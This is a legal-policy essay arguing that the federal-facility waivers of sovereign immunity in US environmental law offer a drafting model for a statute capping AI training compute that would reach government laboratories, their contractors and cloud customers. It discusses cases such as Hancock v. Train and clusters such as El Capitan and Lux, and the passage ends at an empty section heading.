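# Waivers of sovereign immunity in environmental law as a model for binding government AI compute

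## Why an ordinary law does not bind a federal agency

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government, or make it pay, without its consent. In the United States, Congress gives that consent by statute, in a provision lawyers call a waiver. Starting in 1970, Congress put waivers in a series of environmental laws that told federal agencies to obey the pollution rules that bind private firms. Agencies went to court and escaped permits and fines, and Congress rewrote the waivers, most fully in the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 (FFCA). A law limiting how large an AI model the government may train would face the same drafting problem, because a prohibition in ordinary words would probably not cover the government's own computers.

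A statute that said "no person may train a model using more than 10^26 operations" would bind a company that trains chatbots. It probably would not bind the Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the country's largest supercomputers, even if it contained no exemptions.

The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second is like the car's speed. A cluster (a large group of AI chips working together) that runs at 10^20 FLOP per second would pass 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. A training cap is a legal limit on training compute,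 on the speed of a cluster, or on both. It would need its own counting rule because there is no agreed one. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from broad data, but the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

Congress has not enacted a cap on AI training. The compute figures in American policy so far are thresholds that trigger duties but leave developers free to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set one for reporting. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would require developers to submit to federal evaluation above 10^26 operations. The closest thing to a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September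 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules, and describes its target as "companies". If the operative text also applies only to companies, the Act would not cover a government laboratory.

### Four barriers

Four separate rules keep the sample sentence from binding the Energy Department, and a clause that removes one leaves the other three in place.

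Courts presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government, so a law that applies to any "person" may not bind a federal agency. The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019; text on FindLaw). Return Mail owned a patent on a way of processing undeliverable mail and accused the Postal Service of infringing it. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent under a 2011 law that lets "a person" other than the owner file such a petition. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a federal agency is not a "person" under that law. It based the presumption on common usage and on the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes (Ballotpedia's *Return Mail v. U.S. Postal Service* quotes the passage).

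The Postal Service argued that the presumption should weaken where counting the government as a "person" would help it instead of exposing it to liability, but the Court applied the presumption anyway. The Postal Service also pointed out that other parts of patent law treat agencies as persons, since agencies may apply for patents, and that the Patent Office had accepted agencies' requests for an older kind of review since 1981. The majority replied that because the statute uses "person" inconsistently, its meaning in one provision is weak evidence of its meaning in another. A compute bill could fail in the same way if it covered government laboratories in its reporting section but relied on "person" alone in the section that contains the cap.

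Plain statutory text can overcome the presumption. In *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024), a unanimous Court let a consumer sue a federal agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. The Court did so because "person" in that Act includes the government unless a section provides otherwise, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *The United States Department of Agriculture Not Immune Under FCRA*.

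Suppose a state passes the cap, defines "person" to include every government body, and sends a notice of violation to a cluster that the Army runs on a base there. The notice has no force because of intergovernmental immunity, the constitutional rule that states may not regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819. Justice Holmes applied it to state licensing in 1920, writing that a state cannot make federal employees stop work until they satisfy a state officer that they are competent. A state permit for a training run would closely resemble that licence. The broad definition of "person" does not help, since Kentucky's air pollution regulation also defined the word to include government agencies, and in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Supreme Court still excused federal plants from the state's permits.

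The third barrier is sovereign immunity in its narrow sense, which concerns money. If a court fined the Energy Department $10 million for a run above the cap, the department would owe nothing unless Congress had consented to fines. That consent must be unequivocal. In *Lane v. Pena*, available in the O'Connor Institute's online library, the plaintiff argued that two sections of a disability statute, read together, allowed damages against executive agencies. The Court granted that this reading had "superficial appeal" but rejected it because the waiver was not unequivocal. The Court rejected Ohio's fines against the Energy Department on the same principle in 1992, in the case that the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) summarises. The doctrine remains strong. On 24 February 2026 the Court again found the government immune, under the postal exception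 to the Federal Tort Claims Act, in a ruling that *The Mask of the Dictionaries*, a Georgetown law commentary, criticises.

The last barrier comes from inside the executive branch. If the Commerce Department administered the cap and wanted to sue the Energy Department over a breach, both would ordinarily depend on the Justice Department's lawyers, and the Justice Department has long refused to represent one executive agency in a coercive action against another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990), that refusal left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "largely confined to jawboning" when a federal site broke the law. No statute or Supreme Court ruling expressly creates this barrier. It rests on the Justice Department's position, which the Research Service thought arguably inconsistent with the case law, and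 on the department's control of government litigation.

### How plainly Congress must write

Under the "clear-statement rule", courts require Congress to say plainly when it means to bind the government or alter the balance of powers. How strictly they apply the rule depends on the barrier. To show that it is a "person" under a statute, an agency need not point to "an express contrary definition", the Supreme Court said in *Return Mail*, so context can be enough. For state regulation of federal bodies, the Court required in *Hancock* "a clear congressional mandate" that is "clear and unambiguous", and it explained that particular deference is due when a federal privilege would give way to a lesser sovereign. Claims for money against the government require an unequivocal waiver.

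A statute can therefore bind an agency without letting anyone fine it. Environmental law was in that position for years. By 1990, the Congressional Research Service found, almost nobody disputed that federal sites had to comply with the pollution statutes, and all the litigation was about which remedies were available and to whom.

An exemption for federal agencies does not by itself establish that a law binds them. The Research Service noted that Congress borrowed the presidential exemption in the Toxic Substances Control Act from other environmental laws, but nowhere stated that federal facilities were subject to the Act. One can argue that an exemption would be pointless unless the agencies were covered, but the Court rejected a similar argument in *Hancock*, finding that a presidential exemption did not clearly imply that states could enforce their rules against federal plants. A compute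 bill that included a national security exemption for the Pentagon, but did not state that the Pentagon was bound, would invite the same dispute.

Whether courts should read statutes this narrowly is debatable. Robert Percival, in *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism* (1993), traced narrow reading to private law and called it a poor fit for public regulation. Congress had to legislate again to recover what it thought it had already enacted, and each new round gave the interests that had lost the first time another chance to bargain. In 1976 the Court said that Congress could amend the statute if the Court had misread it. That is a fair division of labour when there is plenty of time. Congress took 22 years, from 1970 to 1992, to get from a duty to obey pollution law to state fines for past hazardous waste violations, and a cap on AI training would leave much less time for corrections. Its drafters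 should assume a hostile reading and write for it the first time.

### Federal caps and state caps

The four barriers weigh differently depending on who passes the cap.

| Barrier | Cap passed by Congress | Cap passed by a state |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" leaves out the government | Applies; a definition cures it | A state can define its own term, which does not reach federal bodies |
| States may not regulate federal bodies | Arises only if Congress gives states a role | Decisive; only Congress can lift it |
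| No fines without consent | Applies | Applies |
| Executive agencies do not sue each other | Applies if an executive agency enforces the cap | Does not arise |

The definition of "person" is the first thing to fix in a federal cap, and the easiest. The bar on suits between agencies is harder, because a federal regulator is the natural enforcer and better wording in the cap would not give it a lawyer to bring the suit. For a state cap, intergovernmental immunity is nearly the whole problem. A state could still limit private developers within its borders, but even a well-drafted state law could not reach a cluster that a federal agency runs itself.

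Congress can remove the first two barriers in one sentence, and it has done so for pollution. The usual federal-facility clause in an environmental statute subjects agencies to federal, state and local requirements to the same extent as any person. The drafter of a compute statute has to decide whether to copy the word "state". Including it could in principle let fifty legislatures set limits for national laboratories, but omitting it would exclude the states, the only public enforcers that the Justice Department does not control.

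### What the Administrative Procedure Act already allows

Not every suit against an agency needs a new waiver. People generally challenge federal agencies in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which Congress amended in October 1976. Section 702, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, now forbids courts to dismiss a suit merely because it is against the United States, if the plaintiff seeks "relief other than money damages". *Declaratory Judgment Act and ADA*, a page of the Justice Department's manual on civil litigation, lists injunctions, declaratory judgments and writs of mandamus, which order an official to perform a duty, as examples of such relief. Claims for damages still fall under narrower statutes. Section 702 does not mention fines, and given how courts read waivers, a drafter should not rely on it to allow them.

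If Congress wrote a cap that clearly bound the Energy Department, a plaintiff could ask a federal judge to stop an unlawful training run even if the cap had no enforcement section. The order would have to specify, by name or title, the officer personally responsible for obeying it. For a regulator worried about one dangerous run, such an order may be more useful than a fine.

The Administrative Procedure Act's waiver of sovereign immunity has conditions that are easier to meet in pollution cases than in computing cases. The plaintiff must have suffered a legal wrong or be "adversely affected or aggrieved" by the agency's action. People who live downwind of a smokestack can usually show this, but it is much less obvious who could do so for an AI training run inside a locked building. Unless another statute provides for review, section 704 also requires that the agency's action be final and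 that the plaintiff have no other adequate remedy in court. A formal decision to approve a run might count as final, but the daily operation of a cluster might not. A run that takes twelve days could also end before a judge rules on it.

Section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act also gives courts no authority to grant relief that another statute consenting to suit "expressly or impliedly forbids." If a compute law had its own detailed provision for lawsuits that listed some remedies but not injunctions, a court could conclude that Congress had ruled injunctions out, even if its drafters did not intend that. One sentence preserving relief under the Act would prevent this.

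Courts have generally applied the Administrative Procedure Act to the military departments, as *The Administrative Procedure Act and the Military Departments* recounts. But the Act's definition of "agency", in FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 701*, excludes courts martial, military commissions and "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". A Pentagon cluster that trains a model in Virginia in peacetime is therefore almost certainly covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers a cluster in the United States that trains models for a war under way abroad. *A History of the Military Authority Exception in the Administrative Procedure Act* concludes that the exception is quite narrow, but that Congress in 1946 understood it somewhat more broadly than a modern reader would, and that courts are wrong to assume "in the field" means only the place of combat. If so,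 the government could at least argue that wartime training falls outside the Act, and a cap that relied on the Act for its court orders would be open to the same argument.

### Timeline of the environmental waivers

Percival's history supplies most of these dates.

- **1970:** Congress adds section 118 to the Clean Air Act. Federal facilities must meet federal, state and local air pollution requirements to the same extent as any person.
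- **1976:** In June the Supreme Court rules that states cannot make federal facilities obtain permits under the air and water statutes. In October Congress passes the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the hazardous waste law, with a broader waiver.
- **1977:** Congress amends the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act to override the two permit rulings.
- **1992:** On 21 April the Supreme Court rejects state fines for federal facilities' past violations. On 6 October the President signs the FFCA, which allows such fines under RCRA.

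## Which government computers a cap must reach, and who runs them

A cap on AI training that bound "every federal agency" could still miss much of the government's computing, because federal employees rarely run the biggest machines. Companies and university-led partnerships operate most of the Energy Department's laboratories under contract, and at least one chip maker has put its own money into a cluster at one of them. Before choosing whom the cap names, a drafter has to know who owns each machine, who operates it and who decides what it trains.

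### The largest clusters

The biggest government clusters on the public record belong to the Energy Department. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* describes it as a system for large-scale simulation and modelling, housed in the Secure Computing Facility. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. A private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the laboratory, and *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) notes that the work it reports on the machine falls under an Energy Department contract.

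Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has Frontier, which it describes as the first machine to pass a billion billion high-precision operations per second, and a newer cluster called Lux. The laboratory says Lux has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in over 500 nodes (servers). Lux entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2026 at number 14. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux is the first of two machines AMD is building under a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy. The second is Discovery.

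Lux is harder to classify than El Capitan. Oak Ridge's computing centre operates it for the department, but AMD is a co-investor, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) announced that the cluster would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. The other half go to paying customers, public and private, and to AMD for development and testing.

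Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, runs the Aurora supercomputer and expects two new AI machines, Solstice and Equinox. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Solstice will have 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs and Equinox, due in 2026, will have 10,000. Only Solstice would have more GPUs than Aurora. In July 2026 Argonne's *Genesis Mission* still described both as "in early stages of development". Glenn Lockwood, who catalogues supercomputers on his own website, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located. If Oracle turned out to own the hardware, a cap on "government-owned" clusters would not cover the largest AI machine the department has announced.

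Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is preparing two systems, Mission and Vision, for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The lab's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts their full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Mission will run only classified work.

| System | Laboratory and its operator | GPUs | Owner or backers | Status in late 2026 |
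|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore (Lawrence Livermore National Security) | 44,544 | Energy Department | Running, in a secure facility |
| Aurora | Argonne (UChicago Argonne) | About 64,000 | Energy Department | Running |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge (UT-Battelle) | About 38,000 | Energy Department | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge (UT-Battelle) | Over 4,000 | Energy Department and AMD | Running |
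| Equinox | Argonne (UChicago Argonne) | 10,000 planned | Energy Department, NVIDIA and Oracle | In development as of July |
| Solstice | Argonne (UChicago Argonne) | 100,000 planned | Energy Department, NVIDIA and Oracle; shares unclear | In development as of July |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos (Triad National Security) | NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips, number not given | Energy Department | Due 2027 and 2028 |

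GPU counts are only a rough guide to size because the chips in the table span several generations. A Vera Rubin chip does far more AI work than one of Frontier's.

The Defense Department's computers are harder to count. It runs research supercomputers through the High Performance Computing Modernization Program and rents capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a cloud contract it signed in 2022. Intelligence agencies do not publish their holdings. For someone drafting a cap, the rented capacity matters more than the missing numbers. When the Pentagon trains a model in a company's data centre, the run is governmental only because the Pentagon is the customer. The company owns the chips, and its staff keep them running.

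Coverage is therefore better defined by what the hardware can do than by a list of named facilities or by a machine's purpose. The Energy Department could truthfully call El Capitan a simulation machine, even though its chips could also train a model.

### What proposals for caps ask of governments

One published proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does measure the hardware, and it would bind governments as well as companies. It contains the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues that building AI far smarter than people would probably end in human extinction. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

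The draft sets three compute limits for training and one for hardware:

- **10^24 FLOP:** Training runs above this "Strict Threshold" are illegal.
- **10^23 FLOP:** Further training of an existing model is illegal above this amount. Any training on a model that predates the agreement counts as further training.
- **10^22 FLOP:** Runs above this amount and below the ban need prior reporting and approval.
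- **16 H100-equivalents:** A cluster with more computing speed or chip memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 figure common in American policy. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute used for near-leading models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same compute. They also supply the counting rule that an American cap would need. Operations are counted in the format actually used and at their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, and the higher total applies, so a developer cannot halve the count by switching formats.

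Under Article IV, each country "agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and agrees not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The first promise covers the government's own runs, and the second covers those of contractors and cloud companies. The duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP also covers both groups. By contrast, according to MeriTalk, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate is aimed at companies.

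The hardware rule would catch every machine in the table, and the draft's own examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". A single node of Lux would exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, since its eight GPUs have 288 gigabytes each, or 2,304 in all. The draft acknowledges that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so it relies on total capacity. The rule could also reach too far. Most of what the laboratories compute is physics, and treating a climate simulation as a suspect training run would antagonise the scientists who use the machines. To limit this risk, the draft bans only computation that optimises an AI model's parameters, but monitors the hardware whatever its use. A domestic cap could do the same.

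Lux also shows why ownership alone is a bad test of who should be responsible for a run. Oak Ridge sells time to outside partners in minimum blocks of 175,000 node-hours, and one example it gives is a set of jobs on 3,200 GPUs totaling eighteen days. At the chips' peak rating for AI training, that comes to about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 times the threshold for the draft's ban. Real jobs run well below peak, but a customer running at a quarter of that speed would still reach about six times the threshold. That customer could be a private company using a machine that the government pays for and a contractor runs.

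### Why a treaty would still need a statute

If the United States ratified that draft and Los Alamos then trained a model above the limit, the country would be in breach of its international obligations. A federal judge asked to stop the training run might still have no law to apply.

American courts distinguish treaties that automatically take effect as domestic law from treaties that first need an act of Congress. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The Supreme Court read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later, so it held that the ruling did not bind Texas courts.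 President Bush's memorandum telling state courts to comply did not change the result.

Much of the draft agreement has the same form. A country "agrees to ban and prohibit" large runs, which sounds like a promise to legislate. The separate promise not to conduct such runs is more direct, and a lawyer could argue that it binds the government at once. Even if that argument succeeded, a claim for penalties would fail. Courts require the government's unequivocal consent before anyone can collect money from it, and the draft names no plaintiff who may sue in an American court and sets no fine that an agency must pay.

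Congress has usually filled such gaps by statute. Scher and colleagues point to two precedents: the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which bound American firms to that treaty, and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone case is more useful here because Congress put the new rules into a statute that already had a federal-facility clause, section 118, and the drafters could build on it to cover military bases and laboratories. No American statute on AI training contains such a clause, so a law implementing a compute treaty would need its own.

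The President could order agencies to respect the treaty, and that might work for as long as the President wanted it to. But an agency that wants a larger training run has easier access to the President than a treaty partner does. Percival describes how a similar order was weakened in environmental law. In 1970, President Nixon ordered federal agencies to operate their facilities in line with state air and water standards. When states sued over permits, he replaced the order with one that accepted the states' substantive standards but told agencies they need not follow state administrative procedures. Percival says the new order was designed to strengthen the agencies' position in court. It worked, because the Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in 1976 when it excused federal plants from state permits.

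### Bills in Congress and existing rules

The bills now before Congress treat government mainly as an inspector of AI models. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes two that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. One of them, the Secure AI Act (S.5061), would require providers of powerful models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce. Failure to do so could cost them $100,000 a day or more. The bill identifies those models by dangerous capability, sets no compute threshold, and would not require approval before release.

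That trigger would not cover most of a government laboratory's work. A laboratory that trained a model for weapons research and kept it on its own network would not be introducing it into commerce, however capable the model was. King & Spalding's summary describes duties for providers and a testing role for the agency, but no duties for agencies that build their own models.

Warner's other bill, S.5054, would require data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more to disclose their water and electricity use, whether or not they do AI work. On its face, that could include national laboratories, since Argonne's Aurora supercomputer alone draws nearly 39 megawatts according to the TOP500 list. States could choose to receive the reports and impose fines themselves, but the bill names no federal enforcer for states that don't. If Illinois tried to fine the Energy Department for a late report from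 Argonne, intergovernmental immunity and sovereign immunity would both stand in the way unless the enacted text clearly waived them. The bill could therefore unintentionally repeat the disputes of the 1970s.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, impose reporting duties on developers but do not cap training compute. President Biden's revoked executive order took the same approach.

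### Contractors in the environmental cases

A contractor-operated facility is a site that the government owns and a private or university contractor runs. A cap that applies to a "person" would probably not cover the Energy Department, but it would ordinarily cover Triad National Security, the company that runs Los Alamos. An ordinary federal cap might therefore reach the operators of the weapons laboratories without reaching the agency that owns the laboratories.

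The contractor would not have the agency's immunity, though it could claim a weaker version. Since *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), contractors have been able to avoid liability for work that the government validly authorised and directed. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused that protection to a Navy advertising contractor accused of sending text messages that violated both federal law and the Navy's instructions. The decision gives less guidance on the more likely compute case, in which the agency tells the contractor to carry out a run the cap forbids. A cap should state that an agency's instruction is no defence, or courts will have to decide whether it is.

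A contractor doing federal work shares much of the government's protection from state law. The leading case is *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988). Goodyear Atomic ran a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that the Energy Department owned. Esto Miller, a maintenance mechanic, fell from a scaffold and broke his ankle. He sought an extra workers' compensation award, claiming that the company had broken a state safety rule. Goodyear argued that Ohio could not regulate a federal nuclear plant, even indirectly.

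The Supreme Court agreed that a federally owned plant doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a private contractor does the work, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation. But an old statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal premises "in the same way and to the same extent" as if the premises were under state jurisdiction. The Court found that clear enough to cover Miller's extra award.

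A state cap could hardly reach the laboratory operator that seems easiest to reach under a federal cap. California could cap training by private developers, but that law alone would not let it control what Lawrence Livermore National Security runs on El Capitan.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) limits what states can do even where Congress has let them regulate federal sites. Contractors overseen by the Energy Department are cleaning up Hanford, a site in Washington State that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the state made it easier for federal contract workers there to claim workers' compensation, by presuming that many of their illnesses came from the job. Workers on private or state projects did not get the presumption. The Court ruled unanimously against the state, although the federal statute was essentially the one that had saved Miller's claim. Congress had clearly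 allowed states to apply their general compensation laws on federal land, but it had not clearly allowed them to single out the federal government and its contractors for heavier burdens.

A state worried about weapons laboratories would be tempted to write a law aimed only at them. If Congress gave states a role in a compute cap, the *Washington* decision means that they could hold federal computers to the same rules as private data centres, but no stricter ones, unless the clause said otherwise. That is probably the right default, because it lets a state treat Los Alamos like any other large cluster without letting it use the cap to close the laboratory.

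### Who paid the fines

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department, and FBI and EPA agents raided it in June 1989. In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten crimes under the hazardous waste and clean water laws and to pay $18.5 million. A month later the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at a different weapons plant. Federal prosecutors could punish Rockwell because it had no immunity and because the Justice Department's refusal to sue its own clients, the federal agencies, did not extend to contractors.

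The plea was a partial success for the contractor route. Prosecutors charged no Energy Department official and no individual at Rockwell, although the department owned the plant and directed its work. Rockwell had also lost the contract by the time it pleaded guilty. Criminal cases require proof that somebody broke the law knowingly or carelessly, and this one took almost three years from the raid to the plea. Against a training run that ends within weeks, prosecution would work only as a deterrent.

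A fine on a contractor deters less if the taxpayer pays it. For decades the department's management contracts reimbursed contractors for nearly all their costs, including fines, unless the contractor's senior managers had acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct. A regulator could fine such a company and change almost nothing, because the agency that had ordered the work would pay. The department began tightening these terms after the scandals of the late 1980s.

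The Federal Acquisition Regulation (section 31.205-15) generally bars the government from reimbursing contractors' fines for breaking the law, with an exception for violations that result from following specific contract terms or a contracting officer's written instructions. The exception is narrow in waste cases, because few officers give written orders to dump solvents. But a large training run on El Capitan would follow from a programme plan that the department had approved in writing, so the exception could cover most violations that a cap is meant to prevent.

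Fining the universities and non-profits that run federal laboratories is a further difficulty. In 1988 Congress let the Energy Department fine contractors for breaches of nuclear safety rules, but it exempted several laboratory operators by name, including those at Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore. In 2005 it replaced the exemption with a ceiling, under which a non-profit contractor's penalties in a year cannot exceed the fees it earned under the contract that year. Without a ceiling, an operator that earns a modest fee for managing billions of dollars of federal work might refuse to bid because one error could ruin it. The ceiling also means that fines can take no more than a non-profit operator's profit for the year.

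### Owner, operator or both

Binding only the agency would leave the cap dependent on the waiver and put no duty on the staff who start the run. Binding only the operator would let the agency avoid the cap by moving the work to federal employees or a different contractor, and it would punish a company for following the agency's instructions. Hazardous waste law avoids both problems by putting duties on both parties. Under EPA's permit rules, when one party owns a facility and another operates it, the operator must obtain the permit and the owner must also sign the application. A compute law could similarly require the laboratory to file a notice of each large run and a named Energy Department official to sign it, so neither could later claim that the other had been in charge.

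RCRA's federal-facility clause covers any agency that has jurisdiction over a waste facility and any agency engaged in an activity that produces or manages waste. Adapted to compute, the first category would cover the agency with jurisdiction over El Capitan, and the second would cover the Pentagon when it does a run on rented chips. Neither would clearly cover a private customer that buys time on Lux, so the cap needs a third category for whoever directs the run. A private customer directing a run should carry the main liability, and the laboratory should also be liable if it ignored the size of the job.

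The reimbursement ban should apply to fines under the cap regardless of the contract's terms, with no exception for written instructions. It also has to override Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets agencies grant contractors special indemnities in the interest of national defence without regard to ordinary contract law. Otherwise an agency could promise in advance to cover the fine.

A complete ban would sometimes be unfair, as when an agency insists on a run that its contractor has warned is illegal. In that case, the agency should pay the fine if the contractor objected in writing, notified the regulator before the run started and received a written order to proceed. This would give the contractor a reason to report the run while it can still be stopped. A court could enforce the fine against the agency only if the waiver of immunity were clear enough.

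## Writing the duty to comply

Once the drafter has named the agency, the laboratory operator and the customer as the parties a cap covers, the next step is to specify what they must do. Environmental law shows how much a single word can matter. In 1970 Congress told federal agencies to comply with air pollution "requirements", but six years later the Supreme Court decided that these did not include getting a state permit.

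### From cooperating to complying

Congress first dealt with polluting federal sites in a 1956 water pollution law. According to Percival, agencies only had to cooperate with state and local officials "insofar as practicable", so far as this suited the interests of the United States, and within their budgets. A 1959 air pollution law used nearly the same words. An agency could decline on any of those grounds, and it judged for itself whether they applied. Cooperating did not require a site to keep its pollution below any set level, and neither law contained federal limits. At the time, Congress regarded pollution as a matter for states and cities, and mostly gave them money to build their own programmes.

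The request had little effect. In 1970 a Senate committee called federal agencies "notoriously laggard in abating pollution". That year Congress required agencies to ensure compliance with water quality standards, subject to the country's paramount interest as determined by the President. It then imposed a stricter duty for air pollution. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act ordered agencies to meet federal, state and local "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" on the same terms as anybody else. The duty was no longer limited to what was practicable, and only a presidential exemption could excuse a site. The Supreme Court later observed that section 118 had settled whether federal sites had to meet pollution limits. The remaining dispute was over how to enforce them.

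A compute cap that asked laboratories to respect a limit "where practicable" would repeat the weakness of the 1956 Federal Water Pollution Control Act. The managers of El Capitan could comply fully and still train any model the Energy Department wanted.

### The order that separated standards from procedures

President Nixon's Executive Order 11507 of 1970 may have gone further than he intended, because it directed federal agencies to conform to state implementation plans as well as state standards. An implementation plan is a state's whole programme for meeting the air standards, and almost every plan included permits. Alabama relied on the order when it sued to make federal sites get permits.

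Executive Order 11752, which replaced it in December 1973, endorsed only "substantive standards and substantive limitations" and cited federal supremacy as the reason for leaving out state procedures. The states could no longer rely on the earlier order, which they had been citing, and federal agencies now had wording for the distinction between substance and procedure that they wanted the courts to draw.

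The new order's influence on the judges in 1976 is hard to measure, although Percival says they relied on its distinction. An EPA regional administrator had already told federal sites in October 1972 that they had to meet Kentucky's air standards and deadlines but did not need its operating permits. The Court derived the distinction from the statute and mentioned the order mainly as the impetus for some EPA guidelines. The order probably helped the agencies most by depriving states of the argument that the President himself read the duty broadly.

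A President could do the same to a compute cap while the first lawsuit was pending. If Congress defines "requirement" in the statute, a later order will have much less room to change what the word means.

### *Hancock v. Train*

Kentucky's plan, which EPA approved in May 1972, forbade anyone to operate a source of air pollution without a state permit. The state's Air Pollution Control Commission could ask an applicant for an analysis of samples from its smokestacks, hold hearings, and attach whatever conditions it thought necessary. It could also revoke the permit.

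The commission wrote to three federal bodies with sites in Kentucky. The Army had Fort Knox, Fort Campbell and a depot. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity producer, had two power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission owned a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which Union Carbide ran under contract. All three replied that they needed no permit, but they supplied the data or offered to. Officials at Fort Campbell said Army regulations did not allow them to apply. The TVA sent its emission figures on the state's application forms but denied any duty to apply.

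Kentucky sued to make the federal agencies get permits for their plants. It lost in the district court and again on appeal in 1974. Neither court decided whether the plants were polluting too much, because Kentucky argued that it needed permits to do its job even if every plant met the standards. Also in 1974, the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled that Alabama could require federal sites to get permits. The Supreme Court took Kentucky's case to settle the conflict, and on 7 June 1976 it ruled for the agencies, seven to two.

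Justice White, writing for the majority, reasoned that a heating plant without a permit could not run even if it met every other state rule. On the evidence, closing these sources amounted to closing the federal sites they served. Kentucky was therefore claiming a power to forbid federal operations, and only a clear grant from Congress could give it that power.

He then looked for that grant in section 118. Congress had stated that agencies must comply with state requirements to the same extent as any person, but had not identified the requirements. It had not written that agencies must comply with "all" of them or with everything in a state's implementation plan.

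Kentucky's best argument was that the permit was its only means of getting data from a polluter, reviewing the polluter's timetable and holding the polluter to it, so a duty to meet the standards would mean nothing without a permit. White answered that Kentucky was assuming that only the states could enforce the standards against federal sites, and that Congress had wanted to give states such control, which was what Kentucky had to prove.

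The bill's history did not help. The House had voted for a duty to meet "emission standards", and the Senate for a duty to meet "the requirements of this Act". The committee that merged the two bills adopted the Senate's wording without noting any difference, and its report described both bills as concerned with "applicable standards of air quality and emissions". White thought it would be remarkable for the committee to have put federal sites under state enforcement without mentioning it.

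His last argument came from the Act's citizen suit section, which lets private people and states sue polluters, including federal agencies. Congress allowed these plaintiffs to enforce emission limits, performance standards and timetables, but did not list state permits. White thought it very unlikely that Congress would have given agencies duties under section 118 that could not be enforced in court.

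The result was a distinction between substantive and procedural requirements, and federal agencies had to obey only the substantive ones. Substantive requirements are emission standards and compliance schedules (the dates by which a plant must cut its pollution), and a plant that meets them pollutes less. Procedural requirements are the administrative and enforcement methods, including permits, by which a state sets and polices those standards.

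Kentucky lost under the clear-statement rule. White wrote that the Court might have agreed with the state if the question had not been whether Congress had spoken clearly, since the Fifth Circuit had fairly called the states' scheme "a reasonable one". Alabama then lost its permit case too, when the Fifth Circuit affirmed the original judgment against it in light of *Hancock* (order reproduced on Justia).

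### *EPA v. California*

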